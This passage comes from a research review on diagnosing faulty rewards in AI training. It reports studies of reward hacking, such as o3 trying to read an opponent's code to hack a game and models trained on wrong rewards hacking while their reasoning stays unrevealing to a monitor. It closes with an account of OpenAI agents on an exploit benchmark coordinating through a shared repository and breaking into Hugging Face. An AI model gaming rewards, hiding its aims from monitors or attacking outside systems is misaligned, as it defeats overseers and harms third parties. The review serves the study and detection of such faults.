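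A perfect Fidelity score shows that the language model used the attributions it was given, but not that the attributions were right. Fidelity also overlaps with Soundness, because an explanation that scores 0 on Soundness automatically scores 0 on Fidelity.

Soundness has a more serious drawback for diagnosing rewards. An explanation scores 0 if it contradicts the agent's objective, for example by saying the spacecraft moves left to get away from the landing pad. If a faulty reward had taught the agent to avoid the pad, that explanation would be correct. A model trained for high Soundness could learn to explain every action as a step towards a safe landing, which would hide the fault from the designer.

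*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose among several analysis tools. The agent being explained controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, to keep the lower two at set levels. If a user asks which measurements mattered, the system calculates attributions from the policy network. If the user asks about the agent's expected reward, the system splits the reward function into its terms, runs the policy forward in the simulator and reports how much each term contributes and when. It can also simulate a different action or controller and compare the results.

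In one example, the water in a tank first moved away from its target level, which might look like a mistake. The user asked what would happen if the pumps did the opposite. In simulation, this corrected the first tank but worsened the same problem in the second, and overall control was worse. The original action was therefore better, but the network may not have chosen it by anticipating the effect on the second tank.

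To repair a reward, a designer may only need to know which actions increase it. A forecast split by reward term would have exposed the corridor's step bonus immediately. This kind of explainer can produce that forecast because it has the reward code and a simulator as well as the policy.

The accuracy figures for TalkToAgent measure how often it chose the right tool. Across 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 did so 97.5 percent of the time with examples in its prompt and 96.6 percent without them. Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only qualitatively, so they give no figure for how often the text misreported a tool's output.

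| Explainer | Information from the policy | What the researchers measured | Invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Actions in many states, condensed into rules | Match with known strategies; people's predictions | Far fewer with the rules than without |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Influence of each input on the action | Correct physics; use of the attributions | Errors in 27–42% of explanations from large general-purpose models |
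| Kim and colleagues | Influence of each input; simulated results of the policy's actions | Choice of the right tool | Not counted |

### Agents that write one thing and do another

A language-model agent's action does not always follow from its logged reasoning, even though that reasoning feeds into what it writes next. On the miniature boat race, GPT-5-mini described its own oscillation and kept oscillating. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often something similar happens in a simpler game.

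In the researchers' game, a model repeatedly chooses among buttons that give different random rewards. To do well, it has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as return to good ones. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by combining its average reward so far with a bonus for having been tried rarely, then picks the button with the highest score. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the right button the highest score.

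The paper reports that 87 percent of the reasoning was correct, though the figures in its breakdown add up to about 90. On 58 percent of all turns, the model worked out the right button but then chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. It worked out the right button and pressed it on only 22 percent of turns. The model therefore followed its correct calculations about a quarter of the time.

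Anyone using that log to predict the next action would usually have been wrong, even though the calculation was right. If the model had performed poorly, a reader of the log might also have blamed the algorithm when the model wasn't following it. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, so the gap between its calculations and its actions may be a different size in current agents.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of failure in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid, and the prompt showed the whole grid at every step. The paper describes three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked separately whether that direction was blocked. These cases are only illustrations, and the separate answers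 don't show that the agent's own log mentioned the wall.

The researchers also tried to measure the gap across 3,194 decisions. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position and progress from the model's internal activations. The probes' output served as an estimate of what the model believed about its situation. They then inferred from its choices how much the model valued each state. If g is that value, the gap for a decision is:

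R = (highest expected g of any move) − (expected g of the chosen move)

Both expectations use the estimated beliefs. A gap of zero means the model made the best move by its own apparent beliefs and values. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act without reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

Reasoning therefore seems to make actions fit the model's beliefs better. The probes identified the agent's exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards, so those beliefs didn't become easier to read. The gap also depends on the inferred values, which aren't very reliable. After reasoning, they correctly predicted 45 percent of moves in states kept out of training, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four moves.

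Separating the causes of a failure helps a designer decide whether to change the reward. An agent that walks into a wall may have misread the grid, may value the wrong state, or may fail to act on accurate information and sensible values. A new reward is a natural response only if the agent values the wrong state. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the average gap can't be used to identify the cause of any particular failure.

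### Editing the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss-20b's reasoning affected its moves. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they then forced the model to choose, it gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 percent, compared with 13 to 17 percent for the prompt's original move. This happened even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning.

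A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers interrupted the model partway through its reasoning and added a statement that its second most probable move was correct. They grouped the results by the probability the model was already assigning to the move it eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Share of cases in which the added sentence changed the choice |
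|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Adding a neutral sentence to the log changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the content of the added text influenced the agent's choice.

The reasoning log isn't necessarily a faithful account of how the model decides. To find when the model settled on a move, the researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose each time. In a typical decision, its preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify the point at which the text committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens.

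Much of the later reasoning may therefore support a choice that the model would already have made. A designer who read only the sentence announcing the decision would have a poor idea of when it formed. The model's reports about the grid also did little to explain why its preferred move changed. Across 682 such changes, the accuracy of its answers to six factual questions changed in only 14, so in most cases the model had neither corrected a mistake about its surroundings nor made a new one.

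Editing the activations directly had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. These edits covered only certain layers and positions, so the activations may still have mattered. But the results show that a researcher can read information from a network without having found the part that controls its actions.

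### Rerunning an agent from different points

Designers often can't see a commercial model's activations or its full reasoning. Gerson and Aditya tried a method that needs neither, in a two-week project for the research training programme MATS. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro played a form of tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board against a very strong opponent. A win added 10 points and a draw or loss subtracted 1. An agent could buy hints, which was allowed, or tamper with the game, which counted as hacking.

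To measure the effect of one action, they ran the agent 20 times from just after it and 20 times from just before it. They recorded m, the number of runs in which the agent took a hint divided by the number in which it took a hint or hacked. The effect of action Aᵢ is:

E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

A negative value means that the action made hacking more likely. The calculation requires no explanation from the agent.

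They applied this to four of o3's runs, two that had ended in hacking and two in hints. The important point in all four was whether o3 tried to read its opponent's source code or started a practice game. Trying to read the code made hacking more likely, even though the attempt failed with an error and gave o3 no information.

With 20 runs on each side, an m of about 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. The standard error of the difference between two such values is about 0.16, so a modest effect in a single case could be chance. The consistent pattern across four cases is more persuasive, but Gerson and Aditya call their evidence moderate. They found no clear pattern in the three GPT-5 runs they tested. In one, the actions with the largest effects were ordinary ones, such as reading the game's rules and making a practice move.

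The method identifies an influential action but doesn't explain why it matters. When the researchers rerun the agent from before an action, the reasoning that led to the action changes too, so either the action or the reasoning could be responsible. In one of the hacking runs, the summary of o3's reasoning just before it tried to read the code mentioned avoiding hints to maximise its score. This suggests a motive to test, but OpenAI provides only a summary, which may omit or distort the original reasoning, and the researchers can't edit the reasoning and continue the run.

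They also found that losing a real practice game made o3 more likely both to take hints and to hack than winning one did, but telling o3 in the prompt that it had won or lost had little effect. Tests that change an input could therefore mislead. An experimenter who tested the explanation "I hacked because the opponent was too strong" by changing a sentence about the opponent might wrongly reject it.

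### Two different measures of faithfulness

Some of the best-known evidence against trusting logged reasoning comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, the model's reasoning often did not mention using it.

Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with their prediction test. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, each made up of an original and an altered version taken from another record that differed in at most two features. The observers were five language models, some of them also among the 18.

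The explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model tested. They removed 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the observers' errors, which raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Results were similar when the observers read the model's logged reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks. If they are right, a separate explainer for a policy that doesn't produce language is at a disadvantage, because it lacks this self-knowledge.

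Not all the explanations helped. For 5 to 15 percent of the questions, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

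The hint test measures whether the text discloses one particular influence, while the prediction test measures how much the text reveals about the model's behaviour overall. The same log can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a coding agent accurately explains 99 ordinary changes but doesn't mention that the hundredth makes the code check for the test inputs and return the expected answers. Its log would help a reader predict almost everything the agent did but wouldn't disclose the reward hack.

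For diagnosing a reward, whether an explanation discloses the exploit is usually the more relevant measure. Mayne and colleagues object that tests based on tricking a model become uninformative once better models stop falling for the tricks. This is a fair criticism of planted hints, but a high average score on their questions about medical records is not a substitute. Those questions contain no reward to exploit and require a single answer, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on a long series of actions.

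### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If researchers can measure how faithful explanations are, they can also train models to give more faithful ones. Admoni compared the features behind models' decisions with those behind their explanations across several datasets and model families. The closeness of the match had little to do with the model's accuracy, so a designer can't assume that a more capable agent explains its decisions more faithfully. Training models to prefer better-matched explanations improved the match without making the models worse at their tasks. Admoni doesn't give the size of the improvement in this summary of the work.

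This kind of training creates a new reward that may also be misspecified. A model could raise its score by mentioning the influential features without describing their effect correctly. Its explanations could also match its decisions better because training changed how it makes decisions. That would be fine for a new agent but wouldn't help us understand the old one.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* suggests training on one measure of faithfulness and testing on another. For example, researchers could train a model's explanations to match its feature attributions, then check whether the explanations also predicted its behaviour better. If only the trained measure improved, the model would probably have just learned to satisfy that measure.

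### When a diagnosis needs a faithful explanation

An explanation can be wrong about how a policy decides and still lead a designer to the right repair. Suppose a critic writes that the boat "has forgotten about the race and is trying to hit every target it can see, so it keeps circling the lagoon as they come back". The critic may have invented the forgetting and trying, but the circling is visible in the recording, and the designer can confirm from the scoring rules that it earns points. The designer can then reward progress around the course and train a new policy without knowing why the old one circled.

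The trajectory alone is enough to describe the loop correctly, and the reward function and the environment explain why the loop yields reward. Neither step requires a correct account of the network's computation.

Faithfulness matters more if the designer plans to keep the policy and use it somewhere new. For example, the agent that paced just short of the goal because of the corridor's original step bonus might have learned to pace next to the goal or to pace in the tenth cell. Both rules produce the same behaviour in the original corridor. If the designer lengthens the corridor without retraining the agent, it will pace next to the new goal under the first rule and in the tenth cell under the second. The designer can't predict which will happen just from knowing that the bonus was at fault.

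The choice of repair can also depend on the policy's reasons. In the gridworld with a shutdown tile, Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to walk into the tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. If that account is faithful, the designer should make the tile easier to recognise, and shouldn't assume that the model would accept being shut down. If the model had recognised the tile, changing the tile's appearance would achieve nothing. Deciding whether an agent knew it was cheating also requires knowing its reasons, because accidental and deliberate exploits can leave identical records of actions.

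An experiment can sometimes answer these questions. The designer can lengthen the corridor and watch the agent, or label the tile clearly and see whether the model still steps on it. An explanation is useful even before anyone knows whether it is faithful, because it suggests which experiment to run. The designer has to rely on the explanation being faithful when the new situation is too dangerous or expensive to try, or when nobody has thought of it yet.

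## Experiments that train on a deliberately wrong reward and read the reasoning

Designers read an agent's logged reasoning in the hope that it will show signs of a faulty reward. Ordinary training runs are a poor test of whether it does, because nobody can count the faults missing from the reasoning without already knowing what they are. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) therefore trained language models on deliberately wrong rewards, then checked whether another model could tell from the reasoning.

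These experiments measured *monitorability*, the degree to which a reader can predict a stated property of the behaviour, such as reward hacking, from the logged reasoning. A log can have low monitorability even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out information the reader needs to make the prediction.

### One prompt, two rewards

Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of the same base model on identical prompts. One copy, the control, received a true reward that matches the instruction in the prompt, and the other received a wrong reward for doing something else. They ran the experiment on three base models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano) and three tasks, with three random seeds for each combination.

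| Task | Instruction | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | 1 for keeping to the limit | 1 for exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Highest for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 | Highest for giving 0.9 to Gemini's response and 0.1 to Claude's |
| Coding | Write a solution that passes all tests | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing at least one test and failing at least one |

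The deliberately wrong rewards imitate known faults: rewards that favour long answers, biased preference data and incomplete tests. The word limit was between 909 and 1,472, depending on the model, and about nine in ten of each model's ordinary answers would have fitted within it. In the judging task, human raters had liked the two responses equally, and the prompt included the model family behind each one. An honest tie earned 0.6 under the wrong reward, while full bias towards Gemini earned 1.

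Because the experimenters plant the fault, a program can classify each output definitively by counting the words, checking whether Gemini's score is closer to 0.9 than to 0.5, or running the tests. Nobody has to decide whether an answer looks like cheating. Because the prompts are identical, a systematic difference between the two copies must come from the reward. Many earlier experiments put a hint in the prompt instead, so a monitor could succeed just by noticing that the reasoning repeated the hint.

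The conclusion is least certain for coding, where an accidental bug looks the same as one the wrong reward encouraged. Even without that reward, the control models wrote solutions that passed some tests and failed others in 11 to 15 percent of cases, which gives a baseline for such failures.

### What the monitor caught

The models trained on the wrong reward hacked in 87 percent of outputs on average, compared with 5 percent for the controls. The monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, read the instruction, prompt and reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. It flagged 18 percent of the hacks.

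Hiding the output means the experiment tests only the reasoning, so the 18 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a designer would miss these faults. A word count would immediately expose the length hack, as would Gemini's average score across the judging task, if someone thought to calculate it.

A detection rate can mislead, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every hack. Yan and Hewitt therefore use two scores, each running from 0 to 1, that also count false alarms:

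intervention score = D × √(C₁ × C₀)

reward-intent score = F × C₀

C₀ is the share of the control model's outputs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. C₁ is the same share for the wrongly rewarded model's outputs that aren't hacks. D is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, adjusted for those that would have happened anyway and capped at 1. F is the share of all outputs from the wrongly rewarded model, hacks or not, that the monitor flags.

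Suppose each copy produces 100 outputs. The wrongly rewarded model hacks in 60 of them and the control in 12, so the wrong reward accounts for (60 − 12)/60, or 80 percent, of the hacks. The monitor flags 24 of the 60 hacks, or 40 percent, so D is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. It also flags 4 of that model's other 40 outputs and 10 of the control's 100, so C₁ and C₀ are both 0.9.

intervention score = 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.45

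reward-intent score = 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

Suppose the reasoning reveals the wrong aim more often, even when the hack fails, so the monitor flags 30 of those 40 other outputs instead of 4. C₁ drops to 0.25 and F rises to 0.54. The intervention score falls to 0.24 because the extra flags are on outputs that were not hacks, while the reward-intent score rises to 0.49 because those flags correctly identify a model that learned from the wrong reward. A designer looking for a faulty reward should probably care more about the reward-intent score, whereas someone deciding whether to block a particular output needs the intervention score.

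In the experiment, the intervention score averaged 0.13 and the reward-intent score 0.17. No combination of model and task scored above 0.34 on either.

### Reasoning that kept to the instruction

On the length task, some outputs were three times the word limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it, so a reader of the log would have thought the model was trying to follow its instructions. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

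In some coding runs, the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the solution, which the monitor could check for bugs. In others, it shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. The scores for the two gpt-oss models therefore varied widely between seeds. For gpt-oss-20b, the average intervention score and the spread around it were both 0.27.

Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mostly about what is in the prompt, which includes the word limit but not the reward, while still learning to produce whatever earns reward. If the reasoning shows no sign of the hack, a stronger monitor can't find one there. As a monitor, GPT-5.6-luna did better than the older GPT-4.1-mini on the length and coding tasks, but it detected no more hacks than the older model in the judging task.

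Another test suggests that the reasoning still influenced the output, at least for length, even though it did not state what the reward favored. The researchers took reasoning from the wrongly rewarded models, gave it to the untrained base model and let that model write the answer. The base model then exceeded the word limit in 85 to 93 percent of cases. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, and an answer that covered them all came out too long.

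Another possible explanation is that the wrong reward directly contradicts the prompt, which few real rewards do. Yan and Hewitt repeated the length experiment with the word limit removed from the prompt. The average intervention score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, and the reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Only gpt-oss-120b became easier to monitor, because it listed even more topics. So the problem can occur without a direct contradiction. But in this version a long answer breaks no instruction given to the model, so it's less clear what candid reasoning would look like.

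### Inferring the reward from outputs and scores

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy called *reward description training*, which first looks for the fault in the model's outputs and their rewards rather than in its reasoning. During the first training run, they save the model's outputs on 50 set-aside prompts every ten steps, along with each output's reward. Early outputs mostly get low rewards and later ones get higher rewards, so the collection shows what changed as the reward rose.

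After training, the researchers pick the five prompts whose outputs varied most in reward. They show the language model GPT-5.6-terra a range of scored outputs for each prompt and tell it that the stated intent may or may not match the reward. The model then writes eight candidate descriptions of what increases the reward, each a sentence or two long.

The researchers put each description into the prompt of the untrained base model and keep the one that most increases the reward its outputs earn. This is a sensible check, since a description that misses what earns reward would usually not help the model earn more.

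For the wrong length reward, one chosen description was that high reward went to responses "exceeding the 1,351-word limit". For judging, the descriptions correctly identified the preference for Gemini, and some gave the target score of about 0.9. These diagnoses of the reward came from comparing outputs and scores, without using the agent's account of itself.

The printed coding descriptions correctly state that the reward favours incorrect solutions, but omit that a solution must also pass at least one test. A model that follows them can therefore fail all ten tests and earn nothing. Some descriptions of the true coding reward are wrong. The description for Nemotron's control model was that the reward favoured code resembling a reference solution over code that was merely correct, but the reward depended only on test results. A designer who trusted this description would have looked for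 a fault that didn't exist. Raising the base model's reward is evidence that a description is useful advice, but several different descriptions can raise it.

### Training the model to state the reward

The second half of the method trains a fresh copy of the base model on the same reward. The chosen description is added to each prompt for half of the attempts. In those attempts, the model tends to repeat the description in its reasoning, act on it and get a higher reward. The training update then treats those attempts as responses to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to state the aim in its reasoning without being given the description.

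The other half of the attempts never include the description. In early experiments, the researchers included it every time, and almost all the reasoning stated the aim, whether the attempt was good or bad. Training depends on differences in reward between attempts, so it did not favour stating the aim. Mixing attempts with and without the description restored the contrast.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85 percent of hacks, up from 18 percent. The reasoning now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The scores below are averages over the three models.

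| Task | Intervention score, before → after | Reward-intent score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The two coding scores differ for the reason shown in the worked example. The monitor correctly flagged an intention to write faulty code, but when the code failed every test, the output didn't count as a hack, so the flag counted as a false alarm. The method didn't help gpt-oss-120b on the length task. After the new training, the model hacked in 45 percent of outputs, down from 100, and neither of its scores improved.

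False alarms on the control models also increased, most of all in the judging task, where Nemotron's reward-intent score was 0.15. If the monitor caught at least half of the hacks, that score means it cleared at most about 30 percent of the control model's outputs. The cause was the description of the true reward, which called for giving the two responses equal scores "regardless of response quality". That instruction looks suspicious in the reasoning of a judge that is supposed to be fair.

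Yan and Hewitt count these flags as mistakes, but the monitor was arguably right to raise them. Rewarding a tie is correct only because the researchers selected pairs that people liked equally. A judge trained this way might also call a tie between a good response and a terrible one. The flags pointed to this weakness in the "true" reward, which was itself a proxy for fair judging.

Reward description training doesn't fix the reward, and the models trained this way still hacked in 79 percent of outputs. A designer who only wants to know what is wrong with the reward could stop once the description is written and tested, then change the reward before training again. The second training run is more useful when nobody can fix the reward in time, or when the model will later be used where people can check only its reasoning.

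### Admitting hacks that the designers anticipated

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also trained models to be open about hacking, but before reinforcement learning started. Their examples contained hints pointing to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They rewrote the reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then ran reinforcement learning with new kinds of hint that signalled which wrong answers would earn reward.

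*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a post for Scale AI, the data company whose researchers did the work, reports that transparency rose from 11 to 94 percent. Siegel and Turpin say they aimed for admission rather than prevention because, on hard problems, it is extremely difficult to stop a model from learning what its grader rewards.

The 94 percent and the 85 percent from reward description training come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. It is more useful to compare what designers must know before using each method. To write the fine-tuning examples, they must know that the hack will involve a hint in the prompt, though not which hint. The wrong rewards for length, judging and coding came with no hint, so the model would have had nothing to acknowledge. Reward description training works from the outputs and their scores alone, but it requires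 a complete first run on the faulty reward.

### Reasoning that the reward doesn't support

Rewarding only a model's output can also change its written reasoning, because the same network produces both. Yan and Hewitt credit this point to Drori and colleagues' *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), which they group with studies of models trained under pressure from a monitor. Yan and Hewitt's own experiment used no monitor during training, so they could attribute the uninformative reasoning to the wrong reward alone.

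Reasoning can deteriorate even when the reward is right, so a control for length and coding may not settle how much a wrong reward adds. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a very small language model, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, on simple games, rewarding success but not the quality of the reasoning. In one game, the model chose between two options, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix gave a reward of about 0.15, while Dragon gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time, so Dragon was better on average.

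Before training, the model wrote varied guesses about what the arms' names might imply. After 150 steps, it wrote near-identical sentences such as "After analyzing both arms, my intention was to choose Arm Dragon." A reader could predict the action perfectly from this sentence, and Dragon was the right choice, but the sentence gives no reason for choosing it. The researchers call this collapse into repeated reasoning an "Echo Trap".

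Reasoning still helped in that game, where success fell from 100 to 81 percent if the model was trained without it. It made almost no difference in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets over several turns, where the model succeeded 21.5 percent of the time with reasoning and 20.7 percent without. The reasoning also grew shorter during training. Some attempts succeeded even though the reasoning was incoherent or invented, and they earned as much reward as attempts with sound reasoning. The researchers deducted a little reward when the model left out the required reasoning section, which encourages the model to write something there but doesn't make it true.

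A designer therefore can't treat empty or mistaken reasoning as a sign of reward hacking. On a frozen-lake game, an ordinary statistic, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same starting position, gave a useful warning of this kind of collapse. It fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not collapse until step 90.

The RAGEN researchers propose rewarding good reasoning as well as good outcomes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples made models' reasoning more concrete, with more intermediate steps and explicit calculations. However, the models trained with additional rewards did not keep the variety of language in their reasoning.

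### Explaining the reward instead of the agent

Many language models learn from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to score each response. Nobody writes its rules down, so a designer can't read them to find a fault. Two methods from 2026 are designed to put those rules into words without relying on the agent's reasoning.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward from how training changed the model's behaviour. In the usual theory of this kind of training, responses that the reward favours become more likely. The reward of a response is, up to scaling and a constant for each prompt, the logarithm of how much likelier training made it. The researchers give a new network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the one from the trained model. If Rᵢ is the network's score for response i, the probability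 it assigns to that response is:

exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The researchers use the scores that solve this puzzle as the reconstructed reward. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal representation into a small number of active features, splits each score into a sum of contributions from those features. To find the features responsible for hacking, the researchers compare each feature's contribution on known hacked responses with its usual contribution. They select features whose contribution raises the reward and is at least about two standard deviations above its usual level. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate each feature most and gives the feature a name.

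Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they could look up. The rank correlation between reconstructed and real scores was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order. They also trained new models on the reconstructed reward, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the originals' 46 to 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

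For a reward that favoured length, the method found 22 features, including needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding. Across three kinds of hacking, the total contribution of the suspicious features was higher for a randomly chosen hacked response than for a clean one 86 to 91 percent of the time. The same comparison gave 68 to 72 percent for the original reward and 58 to 79 percent for simple rules suited to each kind of hacking. The simple rule for length did best, at nine points below the full method.

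When the researchers retrained a model with a penalty on the suspicious features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. This supports the choice of features, but not necessarily the names GPT-4o gave them. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked responses, so someone must already have noticed the problem. Since different rewards can produce the same behaviour, the reconstructed reward may explain what the model learned without matching the reward used to train it.

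*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) queries the reward model directly. It gives a language model a prompt and two responses, and asks why the reward model scored one above the other. The explanation must name a behaviour that can be added or removed by editing, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

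In one example, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Making a better response less direct lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both scores moved as predicted, but the added sentence also made the muddled response more clearly correct, so some of the rise may have come from correctness, which is not part of the explanation.

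The researchers used the results of these edits to train the explainer to favor explanations that passed both tests. For one reward model, this raised the share passing both from 32 to 48 percent, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o without such training. Across all the reward models and explainers, only 38 to 48 percent of explanations passed both tests after training.

Predictions of which response the reward model preferred, made using the same explanations, were correct 82 to 92 percent of the time. As with explanations of agents, accurate predictions don't show that the stated cause is right, so a designer who relied only on them to repair the reward could easily remove the wrong thing.

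He and colleagues then tested repairs. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six habits that one reward model seemed to favour without good reason, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details. They added these habits to responses that people had rejected, and retrained three reward models to still prefer the better response. They compared this with retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

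| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

These are scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists such tricks. More than half of each gain came from extra training data of any kind. On another test, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, though Skywork improved by less than a point in total. The control group makes this better evidence than most reward-repair trials offer. Naming the fault helped more than retraining alone, but a designer who compared only the scores before and after would have overestimated the effect of the explanations.

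## Case reports from training runs and deployed agents

Researchers also find faulty rewards that nobody planted. These cases show how people find a fault when they aren't looking for a known one, but they are a biased sample because a fault is reported only if someone notices it and decides to publish. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often a written record reveals a fault or how often everyone misses it.

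### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. In one task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character more than five levels down, and gets a reward of 50 only when it succeeds. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

To guide the agent, the researchers added a second reward based on a language model's preferences. NetHack prints short messages about events, such as "The door opens." Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play, and a small network learned from those choices to give each message a score. The more often a message has already appeared in an episode, the less the agent earns for it, which limits what it can gain by repeating one event. The agent's reward is a weighted sum:

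reward = α₁ × (message reward) + α₂ × (task reward)

Agents trained on this sum completed the oracle task about 30 percent of the time, which looked like a breakthrough until the researchers inspected the play and found that the agents almost never went past the first level. The oracle lives below the fifth level, so the level count alone was enough to show that something was wrong with the success rate.

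The researchers had to follow the play step by step to find out what had happened. The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, which it killed and ate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and Dharna and colleagues explain that each monster's appearance changes at random at every step. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The environment checked only whether a character with that appearance was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

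This diagnosis was based on the agent's actions and the game screen. Llama 2's prompt asked it to analyse each pair of messages before choosing one, so it wrote a good deal about NetHack. But it compared single messages from games that other agents had played before the new agents began training. It therefore could not comment on the exploit, even though the reward was partly based on its choices.

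Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but the combination did not. The term describes the result well, but it might lead a designer to blame the reward weights when the task reward itself was already wrong. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the exploit. With the message reward added, they learned the survival skills they needed to reach it.

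To test a fix for the faulty check, the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. With this change, agents succeeded less often but still did well. This supports the diagnosis and shows that the method could also solve the task properly.

In another experiment, the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much. The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon to look for the oracle and didn't exploit the faulty check, which was still in place. If the researchers had started with that wording, they might never have discovered the fault.

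### Agents that attacked Hugging Face for clues about a scorer

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had far more text to work with in this case. The evidence about the agents' motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days on OpenAI's premises.

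OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack.

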